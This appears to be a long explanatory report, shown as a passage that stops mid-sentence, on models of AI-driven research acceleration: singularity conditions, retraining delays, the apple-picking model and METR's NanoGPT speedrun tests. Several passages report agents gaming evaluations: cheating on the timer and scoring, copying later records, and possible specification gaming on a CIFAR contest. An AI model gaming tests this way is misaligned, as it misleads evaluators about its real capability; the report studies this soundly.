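When growth accelerates, "doubling time" can mean either how long a doubling would take at the current growth rate or how long the first doubling actually takes as growth speeds up. Li and colleagues use a growth exponent of 1.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months as an illustration. With these values, the continuous equation reaches infinity after 16.65 months under the first definition and 19 months under the second.

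### Does the choice of measure matter?

Chess engines have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which the ratio of two players' scores gives the odds that one beats the other. On that measure, the same progress is exponential. Ord doesn't think there is an agreed way to choose between such scales for AI, so whether AI progress is faster than exponential may depend on the scale used.

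Whether there is a singularity depends much less on how A is measured. If A passes every finite level before some date, its logarithm does too, because the logarithm of a quantity grows without bound whenever the quantity does. Ord calls two measures similar if neither can grow without bound unless the other does, so any conclusion about a singularity on one measure also holds on a similar one. The condition on generation times doesn't involve A, so rescaling A can't affect it.

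But not all measures are similar in this sense, and the time horizon needs care. A system with a constant 1% chance of failing in each hour of work would complete about half of all 69-hour tasks, so its 50% time horizon would be about 69 hours. If the chance of failure fell to 0.1%, the horizon would be about 690 hours. If it fell to zero, the horizon would be infinite, while the success rate would only rise to 100%.

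METR's time horizon isn't exactly the same as the average time between failures, but Ord thinks it is close enough for the same thing to happen. An infinite horizon would mean that a system never failed at the kinds of task in METR's tests. It could still lack creativity or learn slowly from new examples, and other systems might solve much harder problems. METR's current tasks are too short to measure horizons beyond 16 hours. A longer horizon also wouldn't necessarily shorten the generation time, because it measures the length of the tasks a system can do rather than how fast it works.

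Efficiency has a similar problem, which matters for most of the models that use r. Ord isn't sure that current methods would produce a system that was good at everything, even with unlimited effective compute. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, so performance might level off where they can't. In that case, an infinite value for efficiency wouldn't imply unlimited intelligence.

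### A floor under the generation time

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI system improving its own scaffold, the software that lets a model plan and use tools. A better pre-training method takes months to bring any benefit, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of the whole, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements if everything else stays the same.

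If the generation time has a floor, and each round multiplies A by the same factor, he expects an explosion to go through four phases. At first, human researchers produce steady exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

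Suppose each round doubles efficiency and takes 20% less time than the last, starting from six months. With no minimum time per round, this process reaches a singularity after 30 months. If no round can take less than a month, acceleration ends after about 26 months, and efficiency then doubles every month until it nears the ceiling. By month 30, efficiency has still risen about 8,000-fold, compared with 32-fold if every round had taken six months.

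The floor changes what happens close to the singularity but has no effect before month 26. How much it matters in practice depends on how high it is, and the most obvious way to estimate that is from the time it takes to train a new model.

### How long retraining takes

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would probably slow the acceleration but not stop it. Training a leading system takes about three months, while such systems have appeared about one to two years apart. To double the overall pace of progress, a company has to halve both the time it spends improving its software and the time it spends on training.

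Forethought's central estimate is that software must double about five times before software research becomes twice as fast. Halving the training time takes one more doubling of training efficiency, which an AI company uses to train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a more capable one in the same time. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings rather than five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters more if acceleration would otherwise be very fast. For example, if the pace would have doubled with each doubling of software, it takes two doublings once retraining is included.

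This reasoning assumes that training runs have been getting shorter for some time when AI takes over all of the research. Forethought also made spreadsheet models of a sudden takeover, in which training runs still have their old length and software at first doubles roughly every month. They show how many months pass before capability reaches infinity:

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
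|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The last row also starts from a faster pace than the others. A first run of 100 days makes the explosion take about three times as long, and a 30-day run about twice as long. Forethought calls this a rough research note. It leaves out improvements that work without retraining, such as better prompts or ways to run a finished model with less compute, and these could make the explosion faster.

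All of these spreadsheets reach infinity because they let training get shorter without limit, an assumption Ord doubts. Eth and Davidson also expect better algorithms to make training progressively faster, but Ord replies that training times would eventually stop falling. Forethought concedes that retraining could cause a much longer delay if companies can't spread a training run over enough chips at once.

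If training time halves once for every six doublings of software efficiency, cutting a training run from three months to one day takes about 39 doublings, or almost 12 factors of ten. Forethought estimates that software can improve by only six to 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits, so it might well reach them before training times got close to zero. If training runs could never take less than a month, however, they would reach that minimum after efficiency improved only about 700-fold, which could end the acceleration long before software reached its limits.

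### Large but temporary acceleration

Few forecasters expect a literal singularity, so ruling one out has little effect on most forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Ord himself points out that AI could be dangerous even if it only made research ten times as fast and kept it at that pace, since each year would then bring a decade of progress. His argument also has little effect on Forethought's estimate of a roughly 60% chance of three years of progress in one year, because that estimate depends mostly on the initial jump in pace, which requires no further rounds of improvement.

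The threshold for acceleration survives a delay as well. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the feedback with a number similar to the one that epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

R = χ · a / σ

Here, a is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain that remains after testing and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale. If Jones's equation is written in this form, with AI doing all the research, χ · a becomes λ and σ becomes β, so R equals the return to research, r.

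The delay between an improvement and its effect on research doesn't change this threshold, but it limits how quickly gains build up. A small lead grows by at most a factor of R during each delay, however fast research runs. With an R of 1.5 and a six-month delay, the lead grows at most 2.25-fold a year.

Burtsev's simulations have a ceiling on capability and a fixed delay of six months, and the delay rules out a singularity. Without feedback, it takes 24 years to reach the level he labels artificial general intelligence and another 72 years to reach superintelligence. With the strongest feedback, these intervals fall to four and a half years and less than six months. With the weakest feedback, R never rises above 1, but superintelligence still arrives 22 years earlier than without feedback. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback and the two levels for illustration, so the dates aren't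 forecasts, but the simulations show that a transition can be very abrupt even with a fixed delay.

The time each round takes is a more serious problem for the most extreme forecasts. In Forethought's main simulation, ten years of progress in four months is possible only if AI systems benefit from their own improvements many times in that period. At the median inputs, the first doubling of software takes about 11 days. If every improvement required a three-month training run, there would be time for only one round. Most of the feedback would therefore have to come from improvements that work without retraining, and nobody has measured how much progress those can produce on their own.

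Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for the later training on problems with checkable answers. A record of how long each kind of loop takes, and whether it is getting shorter, would provide information that a curve of capability over time can't. Each company would need to report more than one number, because researchers keep improving the software while a model trains and the different loops overlap.

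## AI agents that find only the easier improvements

Jones's equation describes software with a single number, A, so it treats two equally efficient programs as interchangeable. But one may be much easier than the other for an AI agent, a system that works on a task by itself for hours or days, to improve. It might still contain dozens of small inefficiencies that the agent could find, while the other needs a new idea. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) is built around this difference.

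AI agents can improve programs that experts have already worked on, but they soon run out of improvements. For example, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on a program that trains a small language model. The agent tried around 700 changes, and about 20 of them together improved training time by 11%. Karpathy hadn't found these changes himself, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking research.

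### Apples within reach

In the model, possible improvements are apples on a tree. A human can reach all of them, but an agent can reach only the lowest fraction, q. The share of apples left on the tree is

q · e^(−h·x_H − a·x_A) + (1 − q) · e^(−h·x_H)

where x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on human and agent work, and h and a are the rates at which each finds apples within reach. The first term is the low apples, which both of them pick, and the second is the high apples, which only the human can pick. (Cunningham and Shetty use λ and r for some of these quantities, but both letters already have other meanings in Jones's equation.) A "low" apple is simply one that the agent can find, whether or not people would call it easy.

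Suppose the agent can reach 20% of the apples and finds them 20 times as fast per dollar as a human does. If we measure spending in thousands of dollars, let h be 0.05 and a be 1. Starting from an untouched tree, they pick the following shares:

| Budget | Human alone | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5% | 13% |
| $2,000 | 10% | 17% |
| $4,400 | 20% | 20% |
| $10,000 | 39% | 20% |
| $20,000 | 63% | 20% |

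With $4,400, the agent does exactly as well as the human. But a second human with another $4,400 would raise the total from 20% to 36%, while a second copy of the agent would add only about a quarter of a percentage point, because the first copy has already found nearly all the improvements it can reach. No amount of agent work is worth more than about $4,460 of human work.

The cheapest plan is to pay for the agent first and switch to humans when both find apples equally fast per dollar. This happens when spending on the agent reaches

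(1/a) · ln[q · (a − h) / ((1 − q) · h)]

which is about $1,560 in the example. By then the agent has picked 16% of the apples, which would have taken $3,440 of human work. After the switch, each $1,000 of human work removes about 5% of the remaining apples, just as it would have without the agent. So the agent saves money once but doesn't make the humans any faster.

### Why the starting point matters

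Humans in the model pick apples at every height equally fast, so low apples make up 20% of what remains however long they work. After they have spent $20,000, for example, 37% of the apples remain. An agent that can reach only the low apples can then pick a fifth of the remaining apples, which is still worth up to $4,460 of human work. It can therefore beat the best human result even if it is much less capable than the people who produced it.

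After $1,000 of previous agent work, by contrast, low apples make up only 8% of what is left, and another agent of the same kind matches a human only up to a budget of about $1,200. After $1,560 of agent work, another agent is worse value than a human from the first dollar. Previous agent work also shortens the horizon when we measure it in human working time. Cunningham and Shetty's rough estimates for March 2026 range from about a week to a month of professional work, but an agent would score much lower on a program that similar agents had already improved.

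Real researchers direct their search for improvements, rather than picking at random as the model assumes. An agent that arrives later will find fewer improvements than the model predicts if researchers take the easy ones first, and more if they prefer interesting ideas and neglect tedious tuning. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that people can direct their search, and aren't sure whether this would change their conclusions much. Directed search would at least weaken the claim that an agent's horizon doesn't depend on how much work humans have already done.

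### When stronger models reach higher

A stronger model raises q. If one agent has cleared the lowest 20% of the tree and its successor can reach 40%, the successor has new apples to pick. Progress jumps again, then returns to the human pace. In most models of AI research, by contrast, better AI makes progress permanently faster. Cunningham and Shetty expect the jumps to blur together in practice, because companies release models often and human discoveries create new opportunities for agents.

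The limit can rise quickly. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI had helped solve about fifty of the open problems Paul Erdős left, and that about six hundred remained. He thought the next big advance in models might make a few more solvable. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (METR, 2026) counts three problems from other well-known lists that people had solved with AI that year. One solution was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is much more famous than most of Erdős's problems.

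In AI research, the apples also help to build the next agent. Cunningham and Shetty assume that once people have picked enough apples to build a useful agent, each further apple raises the next generation's reach by a fixed amount, g. Let f be the density of apples at the height that agents have just reached. If agents do all the picking, progress sustains itself wherever g · f is above 1. If g · f is 1.5, a gain in reach of 2 percentage points leads to gains of 3 and then 4.5 points in the next two generations. If g · f is 0.5, the gains shrink from 2 to 1 to 0.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 4 points.

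Earlier human work makes this harder. If humans have already picked half of the apples at every height, each step up yields only half as many, so g · f would have to exceed 2. Cunningham and Shetty present this part as a proof of concept and don't estimate g or f. They suspect that pre-training has few low apples, because testing a change at scale takes so long, and that prompts and the software around a model have many. Agents might therefore produce a spurt of progress in some parts of an AI system and very little in others.

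Setting A equal to [ln(1/share of apples left)]^(1/β), where β is the difficulty parameter, combines the model with Jones's equation. Each doubling of total human effort then multiplies A by the same factor, as it does in Jones's equation when A starts small. For agents, each doubling of effort achieves less than the one before. An estimate of r from decades of human research could therefore be correct but of little use for predicting what a large number of agents would achieve.

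### What humans achieved in the NanoGPT speedrun

METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, to compare agents with humans in practice. Contestants train a 124-million-parameter model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until it predicts text to a fixed standard. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under a minute and a half, a 33-fold speed-up.

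*Expenditure Horizon* (METR, 2026) first estimated the cost of this progress. Two leading contributors reported spending 142 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and the surrounding discussion. After correcting these estimates upwards to match the contributors' figures, METR settled on about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

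This estimate is probably too low. It leaves out the roughly 500 hours that one of the contributors spent that year thinking about ideas and discussing them with others. Spread over his 18 records, that time comes to about 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the two contributors reported. The estimate also omits most of the work behind ideas that contestants took from published research.

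Surprisingly, the cost of a 1% gain hardly changed as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's equation, that would put β close to zero, meaning improvements weren't getting harder to find. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range.

### Six agents with $10,000 each

METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent achieves more for the same money, and above it the human does. In the invented example, the horizon is $4,400. According to *Metrics of Agent Ability* (METR 2026), the horizon is unstable when the human and agent curves have similar slopes, and it has no finite value once agents beat humans at every budget.

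In July 2026, METR reported results for six AI models that had each worked alone, starting from record 78, which takes about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on running the model and renting chips. Agents had cheated in earlier versions of the task, so METR took the timer and the final scoring out of their control. It also reran every apparent improvement more than 40 times, because lucky runs had exaggerated the agents' progress.

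OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to have made no real progress, so their horizons were zero. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, for a horizon of $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster, for a horizon of $3,300. The other two models, including GPT-5.2, had horizons between $600 and $3,300. By comparison, METR values all the human work on the speedrun at about $250,000.

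The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress. METR recalculated them for two other values, and dividing each horizon by the human cost gives the speed-up at which the curves cross:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Speed-up at that point | Horizon of GPT-5.5 | Speed-up at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.1% | $160 | 0.2% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
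| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

If a 1% gain costs humans $2,500 or more, the exact cost barely affects the speed-up, though it does affect the horizon in dollars. The speed-up is then the more informative result, and it is about as large as the gain from one human record. If a 1% gain cost only $1,000, the agents would contribute almost nothing, but that cost is hard to reconcile with the contributors' accounts.

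Some of the gains were also of little use. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, leaving speed-ups of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. He called GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training data the "coolest one". He rejected tricks that worked only because the target was fixed, such as stopping as soon as the model reached the required score. Most of the roughly 650 variants that GPT-5.5 produced were small adjustments to settings.

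These results fit the apple-picking model only loosely. The two weakest agents stalled almost immediately, as the model predicts for agents with very little reach. But each doubling of spending brought the newer agents a roughly similar gain, even when spending was well into the thousands of dollars, whereas in the model gains should shrink much faster. In addition, Record 78 already included some work by agents, which would make the measured horizons too short if the model is right.

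### Does the speedrun represent AI research?

Ideas from the speedrun have been used in much larger models. Its third record introduced Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by the depth of their changes. Together, these records made training 31 times as fast. Shallow and moderately deep changes accounted for a factor of about 21, and deeper changes for a factor of about 1.5. An agent that could find all but the deeper changes would therefore have achieved most of the speedup, but METR's agents were far from that level.

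Four of those 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a human. *Aster* (2026), which presents one of these agents, reports gains of 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6% for three of the four. The six human records in METR's interviews averaged 1.6%. METR judged all four AI contributions shallow or moderate, but many recent human contributions were too, and four cases are too few to show a difference. It is also unclear how much the humans guided the agents, or how many attempts failed.

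The speedrun is easier for agents than most AI research in several ways. It has one fixed score, and a test takes less than two minutes, while checking a pre-training method at the frontier can cost millions of dollars. Computing power also matters much less. One contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", whereas OpenAI spends more than half of its research budget on computing. Improvements found on the speedrun's small model may not carry over to large ones, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable innovations were those whose benefits grew with scale.

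But contestants have searched this one short program thoroughly, and a company's own software may contain many more easy improvements. For example, Google DeepMind's agent AlphaEvolve made an important calculation in training Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%. So agents could do better or worse elsewhere than they do on the speedrun.

METR also tested agents only on their own, while most researchers use AI as an assistant. A person who chooses the direction and leaves the tuning to an agent might do better than either alone, though in an earlier METR study, AI assistance made people slower. In a pilot closer to normal practice, described in METR's research notes, participants had eight hours to speed up a program with help from one of two randomly assigned AI models.

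### Results from newer agents

METR's test left out the newest models of the time, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* pointed out. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* includes them among the 18 models it tested on another version of the contest, where the goal is to use as few training steps as possible. Its figures imply a starting point of about 3,290 steps and a human record of about 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 closed 82% of that gap, Opus 5 closed 54%, Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

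These numbers exaggerate the differences between models, because Fable 5 worked for almost nine days and GPT-5.5 for about one. After one day, Fable 5 had still closed 41% of the gap, compared with 16% for Opus 4.8, and it doubled its gain over the following week. However, the human solutions are public, so some models may have memorized parts of them. In one of METR's preliminary trials, which started from an old record, an agent openly copied later records.

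A better scaffold might also have helped METR's agents, since METR considered its own inefficient and 70% to 90% of the money went on experiments. But METR expected that lower costs wouldn't raise the maximum speed-up much. *Prime Agent* (2026) provides some support for this, as it found that the choice of scaffold made little difference to the final records on the training-steps version.

The forum post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports on a similar contest to train an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled pictures. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the existing record. When they started from an older solution, their gains came mostly from shortening the training schedule. Fable 5 made more substantial changes and reached a claimed time of 1.83 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds for the record. The organisers haven't recognised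 that claim, and there are doubts about whether the solution kept to the spirit of the rules.

If the newer agents can find harder improvements, the effect isn't yet obvious in the NanoGPT speedrun. By August 2026, METR had found five contributions credited to AI, which made up a fairly small share of the total progress. Records have come more regularly since September 2025, after a slow first eight months of that year. METR thinks contestants may have used AI without saying so.

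## Adding up the feedback loops

A faster way to train models speeds up AI research only if developers use it to build a more capable AI system, and that system then contributes more to research. If either step is weak, the whole loop is weak. Cunningham and colleagues calculate whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself. They express the strength of each step as an elasticity, multiply the elasticities around each loop, and add the results. If the total is above 1, acceleration is self-sustaining. With the data available in September 2026, they get a total below 1, but the inputs are uncertain enough that the true total could be above 1.

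They avoid the better-known term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it for very different things. Two of the economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, explain in a research note for METR that some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for AI that improves itself without human help. In their model, the strength of the feedback determines whether growth is faster than exponential.

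### From one loop to two

The simplest loop has one step, from efficiency to its own rate of improvement. In Jones's equation with constant research effort, a 1% rise in efficiency changes dA/dt by (1 − β)%. If β is 0.5, the loop has a strength of 0.5, so progress slows.

AI adds a longer loop, which the economists call the core feedback loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Let v be the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency rises by 1%, and u the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1%. The last step is the duplication parameter, λ. A 1% rise in efficiency now affects progress by both routes, and small percentage changes add up, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

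(1 − β) + λ · u · v > 1

If u · v = 1, the left side is 1 + λ − β, the growth exponent when AI does all the research and the AI workforce doubles whenever efficiency doubles. At present u · v is probably below 1, because people and experiments still provide much of the research effort.

Subtracting (1 − β) from both sides and dividing by β gives a more convenient form. Since λ/β is the return to research, r, the condition becomes

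r · u · v > 1

This version has only three factors, and researchers can estimate r from past growth rates without knowing λ and β separately. But it combines people, AI systems and experiments into a single total, research effort, and so assumes that an r estimated from human research also applies to AI. The apple-picking model gives a reason to doubt this assumption, because in that model agents run out of improvements sooner than people do.

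### A threshold of 15%

To estimate r, Cunningham and colleagues use the finding by Ho and Besiroglu's team that efficiency tripled each year. They assume that research effort also tripled each year, because staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Since the two growth rates are equal, r is 1.

The economists measure capability with the ECI. Because its zero point is arbitrary, they define capability as e raised to the power of the score, so v is the number of ECI points a developer gains by multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.7). A regression of ECI scores on the logarithm of training compute puts v at about 6.5, which means a doubling adds about 4.5 points. They assume that better algorithms help as much as an equal increase in training compute, which may be wrong if many algorithms work best at large scale. The definition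 of capability doesn't affect the result, because using another scale would change u and v but not their product.

If r is 1 and v is 6.5, u has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

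Nobody has measured u directly, so the economists estimate it from a rough comparison. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its technical staff estimated that AI multiplied their output by about four. If the 16-point improvement accounts for all of that gain, each point multiplied productivity by 4^(1/16), an increase of about 9%. At 15% a point, the same 16 points would have made research about nine times as productive.

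A value of 9% would still matter a great deal. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, which fits an r of 1. If all outside inputs were held constant, each doubling of efficiency would take 41% longer than the last without help from AI, but only 16% longer with feedback of this strength.

### Is fourfold uplift plausible?

The economists think the fourfold figure is "very likely" an overestimate. It is based on the staff's impressions, and a METR survey of technical workers found lower self-reported gains, between 1.4-fold and twofold. A twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4% per point.

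Even a true fourfold uplift would raise research effort less than fourfold, because someone who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for experiments and compete for chips. In Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI, labour has about one-third of the weight in research effort. With that weight, a fourfold rise in what people produce multiplies total effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which is 3% per point. This correction is separate from the one for exaggeration and could be larger.

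The 9% could also be too low, because it is an average over the whole period and Cunningham and colleagues expect that u has been rising. Going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 barely helped AI researchers, while going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped them noticeably. If the effect of a point rose linearly from zero at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an average of 9% would mean it reached about 17% by Opus 4.8, which is already over the threshold. But if the true average was 3%, it would have reached about 6%.

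Some of the evidence for a rise comes from how computing is used. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding inference, meaning running finished models to write code, had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently found AI much more useful than before. But the share can't have been above 1% at the start and may have been far lower, so the report doesn't show that inference had become a large part of research computing.

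The size of that part gives another way to estimate u. If a company spends its money efficiently, the share it spends on inference for research reflects how much research effort would rise with 1% more AI labour. The economists multiply this share by γ, which describes how many extra copies of an AI system are worth as much as a more capable one. Older data put γ at roughly 0.15 to 0.3, so one more ECI point is worth about as much as 15% to 35% more copies.

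They stop the calculation here because no laboratory publishes how much it spends on inference for research. But the formula implies that u reaches 0.15 only if inference takes between half and all of the research budget. That would leave little money for experiments and staff, and in 2024 OpenAI spent more than half of its research budget on computing, mostly for experiments. The estimate of γ dates from 2023 and combines two studies of different tasks, so it may be far off for current agents. Still, on this estimate, the 15% threshold looks hard to reach.

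### What if efficiency grows faster?

The threshold depends heavily on r, which depends on how fast efficiency grows. The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Cunningham and colleagues list that estimate but do the calculation only for threefold growth. The other rows below apply their formula to different rates of efficiency growth, with research effort still tripling each year and v still at 6.5.

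| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Extra research effort needed per ECI point | Extra effort needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 19-fold |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 7-fold | 1.8 | 9% | 4-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 3.2-fold |

At tenfold a year, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% implied by a fourfold uplift. So changing a single input within the range of published estimates can turn a loop that is clearly too weak into one that sustains acceleration. The lower estimates of u, 3% and 4%, would still fall short.

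One problem with changing only this input is that research effort may have grown faster than threefold while efficiency grew tenfold. Suppose inference took 10% of the research budget and grew 100-fold in six months, while everything else kept tripling each year. Total effort would then grow almost sevenfold a year, r would be only about 1.2, and the threshold would be back at 13%. The 10% is invented, but the example shows how much the missing data on inference could matter.

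The other problem is that tenfold growth doesn't fit well with a v of 6.5. Together, they imply that better algorithms alone add 15 ECI points a year. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and at that rate it would add another nine or ten points. Yet Anthropic took more than a year to get from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8, a gain of 16 points. If v were 4, the same growth in algorithms and compute would produce about 15 points a year, which is closer to the observed gain, and the threshold would be 12%. A lower v is quite possible, because larger models also tend to be newer ones with better methods, and a simple regression may overstate the effect of size by including gains that came from the methods.

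The 7% is therefore probably too low, but these corrections are too rough to restore confidence in the 15%. In their METR note, Cunningham and Whitfill say the calibration is "very loose" and meant as a first draft. They consider the effect of better AI on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and they don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Acceleration in only some abilities

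The calibration uses one score for everything AI can do. But the core loop depends only on the abilities that help find better algorithms, and progress in those could accelerate without much effect on the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues call these abilities "narrow" and the ones that matter to economic output "broad".

Suppose the two loops add up to 1.2. The growth rate of efficiency then rises by about 15% each time efficiency doubles. If better algorithms keep helping just as much with broad capabilities, those accelerate too. But if further efficiency gains help broad capabilities 19% less with each doubling, broad progress slows by 7% per doubling (1.15 × 0.81 ≈ 0.93), even as algorithms improve faster. For broad capabilities to accelerate, the loops must be strong enough to also make up for this decline.

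The link could weaken for lack of data. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and larger training runs might be enough for them to do the same at finding better algorithms. But learning to manage a project or judge which research questions are worth asking may require data that nobody has collected. The economists think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. Narrow acceleration would probably extend beyond AI research to other work that is easy to check, such as mathematics, games and much of programming.

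The division is less clean than in the model. An AI system that is good only at optimising benchmarks might come across a method for learning from far fewer examples, or for learning while in use. Either discovery could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. But better AI might help find only algorithms that improve narrow capabilities, and the narrow loop might then run for some time without ever producing such a discovery. The paper leaves modelling that case to future work.

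### Growth spurts

AI may also help with only some parts of the software. Suppose training requires two processes whose computing costs add up, and AI can improve only the second. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A follows from

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Each term on the right is a cost. If both processes start with the same cost and people make no progress on the first, gains in the second have the following effect:

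| Efficiency gain in the second process | Overall efficiency | Overall gain from a further 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 0.5% |
| 2-fold | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 10-fold | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 0.01% |

Overall efficiency can never more than double, because half of the original cost remains. The first tenfold gain in the second process provides most of the benefit, and the next provides very little. The loop also weakens from the start, since each improvement to the second process adds less to the next AI system's capability. Progress could accelerate for a while and then stall until AI learned to help with the first process.

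A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to its own limit. For example, if a kernel (a low-level program that carries out calculations on a chip) already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, research can make it at most twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still be far from their limits.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making models run faster or getting more out of a finished model. They expect it to help less with new model designs, which take a lot of resources to test. The NanoGPT speedrun can't show whether this pattern holds for a laboratory's software as a whole, because every test in the speedrun takes few resources.

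Better ways of running models can add another feedback loop. If inference becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, who can look for better training methods and even more efficient inference. This loop adds to the core loop, so the two together could exceed 1 even if neither did alone. For example, a core loop of 0.8 and an inference loop of 0.3 would total 1.1.

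The economists think the inference loop is currently weak, because they read METR's speedrun results as showing that extra copies would soon be of little use. The newer agents' gains hadn't clearly levelled off, but they were small.

### Revenue, chips and data

The threshold of 15% applies to a company with a fixed stock of chips. In reality, a company with better AI earns more or attracts more investment, and spends some of the money on computing power and data. If m is the percentage by which its budget rises when capability rises by 1%, the condition becomes

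r · u · v + m · (v + d) + r · v · m · c > 1

Here d is the effect of 1% more data on capability, and c is the share of research effort that comes from computing power, both for experiments and for running AI researchers. The first term is the core loop again. The second term covers money spent on training compute and data, which improve the next model directly. The third covers money spent on computing power for research, which leads to better algorithms. The formula assumes that purchases grow in proportion to the budget.

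The second term doesn't involve algorithms. With v at 6.5, it exceeds 1 by itself if each ECI point raises a company's budget by more than about 15%. AI companies' revenue has grown roughly threefold a year. If a company's models gained 15 points in such a year, each point would correspond to about 7% more revenue, and the second term would be almost 0.5 from training compute alone. The core loop contributes about 0.56 if a point raises research effort by 9%, so the two would add up to just over 1.

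This rough sum isn't in the paper and is probably too generous, because revenue also grows when more people hear about existing models, and higher demand can make chips more expensive. The sum still suggests that money could matter about as much as better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues leave estimating these loops to later work, partly because most of the laboratories' spending comes from investors' expectations rather than revenue. They also expect the larger economic loops to be slower, since these require building factories and data centres. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

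Data could be a bottleneck or another source of feedback. Developers can probably gain only once from carefully filtering pre-training text, but the supply of practice problems for post-training could grow as models become more capable. Economic activity that involves AI also produces data as a by-product.

### Better chips and a larger economy

Forethought distinguishes three kinds of intelligence explosion by how much AI automates. In the narrowest, AI improves only software. In a broader version, AI also improves chip technology, so each new chip does more. In the broadest, AI also automates chip production and the industries that supply it, so the number of chips can grow much faster than it could with human workers. Each broader version adds feedback loops, which make acceleration easier to sustain but also tie it to slower physical processes.

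Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, put these loops into a single model of the economy. Research in one sector can make research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research and more chips. Growth is explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns. Applying this condition requires knowing labour's share of income and, for each sector, the returns to research and the share of tasks that AI performs.

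If AI performs the same share of tasks in every sector, the threshold is only 13%, according to Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper. A much cruder calculation than theirs shows how the threshold can be so low. Suppose AI does a share f of all work, including research, and the number of chips grows by 1%. If AI labour then grows by L per cent, research effort in every sector grows by f · L. Take the returns to research from earlier estimates, with 5 for chips and 1 for software. Better chips and better software both add to AI labour, so

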